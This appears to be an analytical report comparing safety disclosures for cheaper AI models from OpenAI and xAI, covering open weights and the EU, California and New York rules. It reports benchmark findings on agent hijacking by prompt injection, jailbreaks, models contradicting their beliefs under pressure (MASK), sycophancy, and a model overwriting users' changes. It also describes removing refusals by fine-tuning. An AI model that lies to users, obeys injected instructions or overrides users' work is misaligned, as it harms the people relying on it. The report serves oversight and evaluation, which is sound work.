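The card omits some of the figures behind OpenAI's conclusions about Luna. OpenAI wrote that Sol and Luna resisted prompt injection as well as earlier Instant models, but the table omits Luna. It also wrote that both models performed on par with the July release in refusing dangerous biology requests, but that table omits the July version of Luna, whose score is in the earlier card. Luna's share of safe answers to the most severe requests fell from 94.6% to 93.7%, a small change that could be due to chance.

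OpenAI kept Luna's High ratings, a cautious choice for cybersecurity, where its results were mixed. Luna passed the threshold on the hacking challenges but not on CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on real web applications. OpenAI also ran 13 simulated attacks on whole computer networks and counted each as a success if the model completed it at least once in 16 attempts. Luna succeeded in eight, and one of the five it failed required evading security software. GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had also treated as High, succeeded in ten.

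OpenAI was less thorough about AI self-improvement. It skipped those tests because the August version of Sol had similar abilities to the July version, and it gave no separate reason for skipping them for Luna. Luna is less capable than Sol, so carrying over the earlier assessment is probably sound.

### GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna in late September 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says that the company brought advances from its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, to the cheaper models, including advances in alignment. Both models did better than their GPT-5.6 counterparts in OpenAI's alignment tests, including one for misleading claims about programming work, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026). OpenAI chose some of the tasks because they tend to provoke dishonesty, so the results do not show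 how often the models mislead users in normal work. The comparison still gives customers some evidence about Luna's own honesty, whereas most of the alignment findings in July were about Sol.

Later documents also include alignment tests of the cheaper models. OpenAI's August update had no alignment chapter, but its 7 October update on GPT-6 Sol and Luna has sections on obeying restrictions, heeding warnings and misleading users. OpenAI's addendum on GPT-6.1 Terra, published on 26 October, supplements the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

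The contents lists of these documents show how the coverage differs between models.

| Separate section on | GPT-6 Astra, September | GPT-6 Sol and Luna, 7 October | GPT-6.1 Terra, 26 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety for users under 18 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accepting decisions by Auto-review | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safe behaviour when carrying out tasks with tools | Yes | No | Yes |
| Declining a planted shortcut in hard hacking tasks | Yes | No | Yes |
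| Jailbreaks over several turns | Yes | Yes | No |
| MentalHealthBench | No | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI has used GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer in Auto-review, its check on coding agents. It now also tests whether its cheaper models accept a reviewer's decisions.

Terra's addendum omits some background that appears in the card for Astra, the flagship model. Astra's alignment chapter opens with a section on how OpenAI trained the model's values, while Terra's begins with the tests. Omitting that section avoids repetition if OpenAI trained both models in the same way. But Terra has a later version number than the Astra model whose card the addendum supplements, so readers need to know what changed.

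For GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a 29 October addendum to a "GPT-6 Luna System Card" and the October update whose title names both Luna and Sol. In November, Sol also appeared beside the new flagship in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card. A customer following one product name may therefore have to look in several documents.

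## Small models from xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and other open-weight developers

xAI published separate model cards for two of its cheaper Grok models in August and September 2025. The cards are short, but they give absolute rates. xAI measured those rates with a safety prompt in place, and its own service also filters requests before they reach the model. People who download an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, can run it without either protection, which changes what a safety document has to show. Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral and OpenAI have all released open-weight models.

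### The first Grok cards

xAI released its flagship, Grok 4, in July 2025 without a safety report, as Fortune (2025) reported on 17 July. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August. The small tiers did not have to wait as long. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, covers a fast model for programming agents. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated 19 September, covers a cheaper general model that can answer with or without reasoning first.

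Grok 3 Mini, an older small model, appears in the Grok 4 card only as an opponent in a game called MakeMeSay. In the game, one model tries to get another to say a codeword within 15 turns without using the word itself. Grok 4 won 12% of its games against Grok 3 Mini. xAI ran the game to measure Grok 4's persuasiveness, so the result provides very little evidence about Grok 3 Mini's safety.

The table puts the results from the three cards side by side. Lower is better in every row.

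| Test | Grok 4 (API) | Grok Code Fast 1 | Grok 4 Fast, reasoning | Grok 4 Fast, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, with a jailbreak in the system message | 1% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Malicious agent tasks carried out (AgentHarm) | 14% | 17.0% | 8% | 10% |
| Attempts to hijack the agent that succeeded (AgentDojo) | 2% | 26.9% | 0% | 3% |
| Dishonest answers under pressure (MASK) | 43% | 71.9% | 47% | 63% |
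| Sycophancy | 7% | not tested | 10% | 13% |
| Political bias, from 0 to 1 | 0.36 | not tested | 0.79 | 0.89 |

### Refusal scores that covered only English

The refusal test consists of requests for help with serious crimes, such as attacks on infrastructure or the sexual exploitation of children. In the Grok 4 card, xAI described thousands of requests in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. xAI reused the test for both small models, which answered almost none of the requests.

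xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published in November, contains a correction. Because of a mistake in the settings, the results in earlier cards covered only the English prompts. When xAI tested all six languages, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of the harmful requests with reasoning and 5% without. If each language had the same number of prompts and the English rate was still about zero, the 7% would mean an average of 8.4% in the other five languages.

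Grok 4.1 is a different model from Grok 4 Fast and Grok Code Fast 1, so these rates cannot be applied to them. But the zeros in those two models' cards do not measure how they respond to requests in Spanish or Arabic. xAI deserves credit for disclosing the mistake, which readers could not have found from the published scores.

### Hijacking a coding agent

In the AgentDojo test, an attacker tries to divert an agent from its task to a malicious one, such as sending out private data. Attacks on Grok Code Fast 1 succeeded 26.9% of the time, about 13 times as often as attacks on Grok 4.

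xAI did not mention this gap. It wrote that it had observed "robustness to prompt injections with the mitigation", a sentence that also appears in the cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, where the rates were 3% or less. xAI probably copied the text from one card to the next. In the Grok 4 Fast card, it even describes how it trained "Grok 4 Code".

The result matters because programming agents read files and web pages written by strangers and can often run commands. xAI judged Grok Code Fast 1 to be low risk overall, partly because it has less knowledge of weapons and hacking than Grok 4. That argument does not apply to hijacking, because the damage depends mostly on the agent's permissions. Three weeks later, xAI reported a 0% attack success rate against Grok 4 Fast with reasoning, so a cheap model can resist these attacks.

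All three cards give AgentHarm results only for plain requests. xAI wrote that warning the models about jailbreaks greatly reduced the success of attacks, but it gave no rate for agents given both a malicious task and a jailbreak.

### Dishonesty above xAI's own limit

MASK uses 1,000 questions to test whether a model will contradict its own beliefs. The tester puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, then asks it in a neutral setting what it believes, and compares the two answers. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

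Grok Code Fast 1 was dishonest on 71.9% of the questions in MASK. The limit was 50% under xAI's (2025) Risk Management Framework, which covers malicious use and loss of control. xAI had updated the framework six days before the date of the model card. The release violated the company's policy, according to Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*.

xAI acknowledged in the card that the rate was higher than Grok 4's but did not mention the limit. It suggested that the model's safety training was partly responsible, because the training had taught the model to answer every request that did not show clear intent to do something prohibited. This is plausible, since a model trained to comply so readily may also comply when someone wants it to say something false.

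xAI also argued that the score was not a serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. Yet earlier in the same card, it had given the opposite reason for running the tests at all, writing that customers could use Grok Code Fast 1 as a general chat model. A better defence would have been that xAI ran MASK without the software that the model uses for programming, so the score may not predict how honestly it reports on its work. xAI published no test of that, although a false report that the code works is an obvious risk with a coding agent.

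Grok 4 Fast also exceeded 50%, but only without reasoning. Its rate was 63% in that mode and 47% with reasoning, a difference far too large to be chance with 1,000 questions. The 4-point gap between Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast with reasoning is less certain, at about 1.8 standard errors assuming the two runs are independent samples.

The Grok 4 Fast card contradicts itself about whether the system prompt tells the model to be honest. In one passage, xAI wrote that such an instruction reduces deception and that it had added one for Grok 4 Fast. In the results, it wrote that the prompt it actually uses has no such instruction. Adding a few sentences about truthfulness reduced the deception rate to 21% with reasoning and 54% without. xAI recommended that developers who need truthful answers turn on reasoning and add the instruction themselves. Turning on reasoning means giving up the fastest mode,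 one of the model's main selling points.

### Political bias

xAI measured political bias by asking paired questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and the reverse. Another model compared the two answers and gave each pair a score of 0 for no bias, 0.5 for some or 1 for significant bias. Grok 4 averaged 0.36, while Grok 4 Fast averaged 0.79 with reasoning and 0.89 without.

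An average of 0.79 means that between 58% and 79% of the pairs showed significant bias, depending on how many of the others scored 0.5. For Grok 4, the share was at most 36%. xAI may have changed the questions between the two cards, but it did not say so or mention the increase. It wrote that it had safeguards to improve the model's political objectivity. It also explained that political objectivity matters for Grok 4 Fast in particular because the model runs on the social network X, where bias could affect public debate.

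### Testing small models for dangerous capabilities

xAI tested both small models directly for knowledge that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, after removing their safeguards. In the table, higher scores mean more ability.

| Test | Grok 4 (API) | Grok 4 Fast | Grok Code Fast 1 | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments (VCT) | 60% | 54.5% | 28.7% | 22.1% |
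| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols (BioLP-Bench) | 47% | 39.0% | 19.9% | 38.4% |
| Hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP) | 87% | 85.2% | 72.0% | 61% |
| Hazardous chemistry knowledge (WMDP) | 83% | 77.5% | 52.7% | 43% |
| Hazardous cyber knowledge (WMDP) | 79% | 81.4% | 62.1% | not given |
| Hacking challenges solved (CyBench) | 43% | 30.0% | 22.5% | not given |

The results support xAI's statement that Grok Code Fast 1 is weaker than Grok 4 in every category. xAI gave Grok Code Fast 1 tools, including web search, and expected them to raise its scores, so the comparison probably does not understate the model's ability.

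xAI wrote that Grok 4 Fast "approaches but remains below" Grok 4, but Grok 4 Fast scored higher on cyber knowledge and won the same share of MakeMeSay games. Its lower score in the hacking challenges is weak evidence of a real gap, because the difference is only about five of 40 challenges.

A small model can also be very capable even if it is weaker than the flagship. Grok 4 Fast scored more than twice the human expert baseline on the virology test. xAI cautioned in the Grok 4.1 card that such baselines probably underestimate experts who work on the exact problem being tested.

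xAI wrote that its assessment of Grok 4 Fast on radiological and nuclear weapons was unchanged from Grok 4. It had tested neither model in those areas. For Grok 4, it had argued instead that governments restrict the relevant information and closely monitor the materials. That argument applies equally well to a small model, but it is about external controls and does not show what Grok 4 Fast knows.

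### Grok 4.1 Fast and Microsoft's warning

xAI launched the next model in this tier two days after it published the Grok 4.1 card. That card covers the version in xAI's consumer apps. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Fast and Agent Tools API* (2025) introduces a cheaper model for developers, at $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. xAI promoted it for customer support and finance, and for agents that search the web and run code on their own. The post has benchmark scores and a claim that the model hallucinates half as often as Grok 4 Fast, but no results on refusals, jailbreaks or hijacking.

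Microsoft, which sells xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast through its Azure cloud service, refers customers to a separate xAI card but also ran its own tests. Microsoft's *grok-4-1-fast-non-reasoning* warns that the version without reasoning is less safe than the other models the company tested and offers in the same programme. Microsoft found higher risks of hateful, sexual and violent content and of content that glorifies self-harm, along with "significantly higher jailbreak success rates". It requires customers to use safety instructions and its content filter, but says these will probably not remove all the risks.

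Companies seldom publish such warnings about products they sell, which makes Microsoft's more credible. Microsoft describes its findings in words and gives the scores in a separate benchmarks tab. The findings compare Grok 4.1 Fast with other models on Azure, so they do not show whether it was worse than Grok 4 Fast.

For the other version, Microsoft's *Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning* reports a similar finding about "Grok-4.1", but does not make clear whether Microsoft tested the Fast model or the larger one. Because Microsoft adds a safety prompt that customers cannot turn off, the same model may behave differently on Azure and in xAI's own service, and a score from one is not a reliable guide to the other.

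A model's safety results in one mode, reasoning or non-reasoning, don't reliably predict its results in the other. Grok 4 Fast carried out slightly fewer malicious agent tasks with reasoning than without (8% against 10%), while Grok 4.1 carried out more (14% against 4%).

### xAI's documents in 2026

xAI's *Trust & Safety* page promises detailed model cards for each of its "frontier models". In 2025 the company went further than that wording requires by publishing cards for Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast. OpenAI had used the same word a few months earlier to explain why GPT-4.1 had no report.

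xAI's documentation page for Grok Code Fast 1 now describes a newer coding model, *Grok Build 0.1*, which costs $1 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens. The August 2025 scores do not describe this model, so customers who switch to it should not rely on the older card.

The documentation for xAI's flagship has become much longer. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated 12 August 2026, and xAI revised it five days later. The revised card opens with a list of changes, including corrected results for self-harm and MASK. Google provided no such list when it changed its card for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

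### Why open weights need different evidence

A company that runs a model on its own servers can protect it in several ways. xAI trains its models to refuse, puts a safety policy at the start of every conversation, and uses filters to reject requests about subjects such as biological weapons. OpenAI also monitors conversations with GPT-5.6 Luna and can ban accounts. Only the training is part of the model itself, so when a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the safety policy, filters or monitoring.

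xAI's cards make it hard to tell how much of the refusal behavior comes from the model itself and how much from the system prompt. xAI wrote that including its policy in the system prompt made the models refuse "far more harmful requests", but it gave no rates without the policy. This is reasonable for a hosted model, because xAI adds the policy to every conversation and customers can't remove it. For an open-weight model, the missing rates would be the most important figures, because users can leave the policy out.

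Safety instructions can make a large difference to a model's results, as they did for Claude Haiku 4.5 on malicious coding requests. A developer that published only the rate with these instructions for an open-weight model would mislead readers, because a malicious user has no reason to include them.

xAI separated one layer in the Grok 4.1 card by testing its filter on its own. The filter missed 3% of direct requests for restricted biological knowledge, and 20% when the requests included a prompt injection. For chemistry, the rates were 0% and 12%. These figures help customers of the hosted service, but they would be irrelevant to someone who had downloaded the weights.

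Safety training is also easier to undo when the weights are public. Someone who wants to remove a model's refusals can fine-tune it, which means continuing its training, on examples in which it complies with harmful requests. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can inspect the examples and test the result, but it cannot do this for a model on someone else's computer. Small models are particularly easy to retrain this way because they need less memory and computing time.

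A useful safety document for an open-weight model would therefore include tests after harmful fine-tuning. Developers already do something similar when they test hosted models for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have used versions trained without refusals, and xAI removes its safeguards. For a hosted model, the results give a cautious estimate of what an attacker could obtain by getting past every protection. If the model is open-weight, an attacker can actually make such a version and could also train it on specialist material that the developer had left out, so the same tests may underestimate what the attacker could obtain.

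A developer could reasonably apply a larger model's dangerous-capability results to a smaller, less capable model in the same family. But it would have to measure how much training it takes to remove the refusals on the small model itself.

The timing of a report also matters more for open-weight models, because a developer can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded. The developer therefore has to find any serious problem before release. By contrast, xAI could change Grok 4's system prompt or filters during the weeks before the model's card appeared, and OpenAI could replace the models in ChatGPT when it found a weakness.

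Open weights also help with safety testing, because researchers can examine the model without the developer's permission, test it with and without a system prompt, and study its internal activity. Others can repeat the work on the same weights years later. With a hosted model, the combination of model, prompt and filter may change from one test to the next, as it does between the version of Grok 4.1 on Azure and the one on xAI's own service.

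## What company policies, commitments and laws require for smaller models

Most rules on AI safety reports apply only to "frontier" models, but they define the term differently. Voluntary commitments and company policies define it mainly by capability, so they often don't cover a cheaper model sold beside a stronger one. The EU's AI Act and the state laws of California and New York define it mainly by the computing power used in training. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the two states' threshold, so a small model can be covered in the EU but exempt in both states.

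### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, several AI companies promised to publish reports on "all new significant model public releases within scope". Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), these reports should cover safety tests, significant limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. But promises about particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as examples of models already released. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* called the announcement's explicit focus on frontier models notable.

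A smaller model usually falls outside this scope once the same developer's flagship is on sale. It could qualify if it came out before the flagship and beat every competitor, but this is rare. OpenAI relied on this wording when it called GPT-4.1 "not a frontier model".

"Current" could also mean as of July 2023. The frontier would then stay fixed at GPT-4 and its rivals, and most small tiers sold today would be above it. For example, GPT-4.1 mini matched or beat GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, on OpenAI's tests of intelligence. A moving frontier is the more natural reading of a promise meant to last, but it would, oddly, let a company release several models that equal the best on the market without having to report on any of them.

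The companies intended their commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Whether California's law has already replaced them is debatable, because the law does not require reports on bias.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, have a slightly wider scope. They cover general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

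The signatories agreed to identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models, and to publish safety frameworks. A framework describes a company's methods, so publishing one does not give customers test results for a particular model. Most small models would not count as frontier models. Gemini 3.6 Flash might have counted as one if it were compared only with Google's own models, since it beat the flagship 3.1 Pro on all ten scores that Google listed for both.

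### What triggers an assessment under company frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to releases with a plausible chance of reaching a fixed capability threshold, so it can apply to a smaller model even when the flagship is well ahead of it, as it did to GPT-5.6 Luna in cybersecurity. But the framework makes an exception for risks that an existing safeguards report covers, so such a model might not need a new report.

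Google DeepMind's framework relies more on comparing a new model with the last fully assessed one. A tier of small models that remains less capable than the last fully assessed model may never need a full assessment of its own, even if it is far more capable than the flagship models of two years earlier.

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic also compared a model with earlier ones to determine whether it was "notably more capable." But a developer that wants weaker safeguards for its smaller models has to justify them, so Anthropic had a reason to test Haiku 4.5 directly. Anthropic has since changed its thresholds, and again ran its own tests on Haiku 5.5.

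Company promises to publish are less precise than these triggers. Google has said that it publishes a report once a model leaves the experimental stage, while xAI promises model cards for "frontier models". The frameworks concern severe harm, so they would not require Google to disclose that 3.8 Flash broke its content rules more often in languages other than English, or OpenAI to disclose that Luna overwrote users' changes more often than Sol. Both companies published those results anyway.

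### The EU's compute threshold and Model Reports

The EU's AI Act has documentation and copyright rules for general-purpose models, and stricter rules for those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or multiplication).

A common estimate of training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters active for each token and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the 10²⁵ threshold. A model with 30 billion active parameters and the same number of training tokens would need 3.6 × 10²⁴. The threshold can therefore apply to the larger of the small models but not to the smallest. Developers seldom publish N or D, so outsiders usually cannot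 calculate the training compute of a particular model this way.

Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules for systemic risk. The Commission describes this chapter as relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

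A company that signs the chapter must write a Model Report before it puts a model with systemic risk on the market. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and include the results of all relevant tests, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. One report can cover several models if the assessment of one can't be understood without the others. OpenAI similarly covered Sol, Terra and Luna in one system card.

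Companies send the Model Report to the EU's AI Office and have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". A smaller model could therefore have a detailed report that its customers never see.

### Models "similarly safe or safer"

The Code has lighter rules for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Normally, the reference model has been through a full assessment and the AI Office has its report. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the three conditions, which the developer must check separately for each systemic risk:

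- The developer does not foresee the new model causing harm in a materially different way.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on short benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The developer can disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- There are no known differences in capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk materially.

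A model that meets these conditions needs neither outside evaluators nor a published summary. Its developer must still give the AI Office a justification for the comparison and leave a safety margin wide enough to account for uncertainty. In *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos illustrates the clause with Anthropic's three model sizes, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. A company that trains them together could show that Opus is safe and apply similar safeguards to the smaller two.

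These conditions cover more than Google's public argument for Gemini 3.6 Flash did. Google addressed performance in the areas its own framework covers, but the Code also requires a comparison of general ability. 3.6 Flash scored clearly higher than 3.1 Pro on benchmarks, so it would have difficulty qualifying with 3.1 Pro as its reference model. Google may have used another reference model or given the AI Office a different argument.

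The third condition would matter for GPT-5.6 Luna, which lacks the activation classifiers that protect Sol. OpenAI could argue that Luna's lower ability makes up for the missing classifiers, but it would still have to address the difference under the Code.

The rule on reference models has a weakness. Any model on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference without a full assessment if the developer knows it well and there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. GPT-4.1 meets the date requirement even though OpenAI released it without a safety report. The weakness matters less as new small models overtake the models of early 2025.

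The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the rules on systemic risk. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and suggested that the Commission consider raising the threshold. A higher threshold would let regulators concentrate on the most capable models but also remove many small tiers from the rules.

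### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first state law specifically about frontier AI safety and transparency, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year after SB 53. The amended version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 copies California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

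Both laws define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts operations from the original training run and from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its answers. A model that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations in its original run and 3 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning would be a frontier model, regardless of its price or position in the model family.

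A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and how much outside parties were involved. In New York, a system card or model card containing this information is enough.

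Neither law gives a numerical test for "substantially modified". Large developers must explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a model meets that description, so a company has considerable say over whether an update such as the August version of Luna would need a new report.

The required risk summaries are also limited to catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A report could meet the legal requirements without including how often the model produces hate speech, invents facts or gives bad advice about self-harm.

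The California Legislature acknowledged in *California SB 53* (2025) that models "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and might need additional legislation. But federal law could move in the opposite direction. According to Cooley, the White House was urging Congress in March 2026 to override state AI laws.

### The deleted clause on distilled models

The earlier text of New York's law would have covered many more small models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) counted a model as a frontier model if its developer had distilled it from another frontier model and the computing for its final training run cost more than $5 million. The 2026 amendment removed this clause.

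The $5 million limit would have excluded few student models trained with a tenth of their teacher's computing power. Under the 2025 text, the teacher's training had to cost more than $100 million, so training such a student would cost more than $10 million at the same price per operation.

But the clause applied only to student models with "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the teacher's, so the developer of a much weaker nano model could have argued that the clause did not cover that model. The 2025 text also required companies to publish their safety protocols and keep records of tests, but not to publish results for each model. The amendment introduced public reports on individual frontier models but removed distilled models from the definition.

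Under the current wording, a company could be legally required to have a report for one small model but not for another with the same size and abilities, depending on how it made them. If engineers prune a flagship and retrain what remains, they are modifying an existing foundation model, so the flagship's training should count towards the total. If they train a new network on the flagship's outputs, the most natural reading is that only the new network's training counts.

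### One distilled model under each definition

Suppose a large developer spends $500 million training a flagship model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations. It then spends $50 million training a new, smaller network on the flagship's outputs with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The smaller model is weaker than the flagship, which is already on sale.

| Rule | Does it cover the smaller model? | What the developer must publish |
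|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | No, unless the frontier is fixed at July 2023 | Nothing, or a full report on the fixed reading |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | No, because it does not match the most advanced models | Nothing about this model |
| EU AI Act and Code | Yes, because it used more than 10²⁵ operations | A summary if necessary, but none if the model is "similarly safe or safer"; the AI Office gets a Model Report |
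| California SB 53 | No, because it used less than 10²⁶ operations | Nothing about this model |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | No, for the same reason | Nothing about this model |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 text | Yes, if its capabilities are similar to the flagship's | The company's safety protocol |

A student model trained with a tenth of its flagship's operations exceeds the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations if the flagship used more than 10²⁶, and California's threshold of 10²⁶ if the flagship used more than 10²⁷. When a flagship only just qualifies as a frontier model in California, such a student is therefore exempt there but presumed to have systemic risk in the EU.

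This calculation leaves out the flagship's training. If regulators included it, the smaller model's total would be 5.5 × 10²⁶, and all the current laws would cover the model.

### What outside scorecards grade

Scorecards could encourage companies to publish more than the law requires, but the main ones mostly cover flagship models. In the first Foundation Model Transparency Index (2023), Bommasani and colleagues scored each developer on its flagship, such as GPT-4 for OpenAI and PaLM 2 for Google.

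The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, publishes the AI Safety Index. Its table on outside testing, *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), covers eight models, one per company, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a table on how hard developers try to bring out a model's full abilities, covers the same eight. Neither table includes a Haiku, Flash, mini or nano model.

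Choosing one model per company keeps the comparison manageable and focuses it on the most capable models. But a company could publish an excellent report on its flagship and nothing on its smaller models without losing marks on either measure. A simple addition would be to check whether every model on a company's price list has its own safety results.

### Should small tiers have lighter reports?

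The case for lighter reports is strongest for dangerous capabilities. If a flagship model cannot help a novice make a weapon, a model with less relevant knowledge probably cannot either. Samwald and colleagues base the Code on this kind of proportionality and write that companies need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate.

Full assessments can also take longer than the gap between releases. The Code suggests at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, for most tests of systemic risk, while Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash only about three weeks after 3.7 Flash. Developers can start testing before a launch, but repeating every test would delay some updates. Waiting can leave customers less safe when the new model is much better protected than the old one, as Claude Haiku 5.5 was against hidden instructions.

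The main argument against lighter reports is that lower capability does not mean less everyday harm. The expected number of violations is the violation rate multiplied by the number of answers. For example, a flagship model that breaks the rules in 0.1% of 10 million answers produces 10,000 violations, while a smaller model that breaks them in 0.2% of 100 million answers produces 200,000. The Code lists the number of users among the possible sources of systemic risk.

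Smaller models may also have weaker safeguards than the flagship, or behave worse. Luna has weaker safeguards than Sol, and it behaved worse with gore and with users' files. A customer who saw only Sol's results would have underestimated both problems.

Expert red-teaming and laboratory trials cost nearly as much for a cheaper model, so it is reasonable to reuse the flagship's results to save money. But cost is a poor reason to skip automated tests of content safety. At GPT-6 Luna's launch price, 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $5, plus the cost of the prompts and grading. Developers can therefore afford to test each smaller model for refusals, hallucinations and resistance to hidden instructions, even when they rely on the flagship's results on weapons risks.
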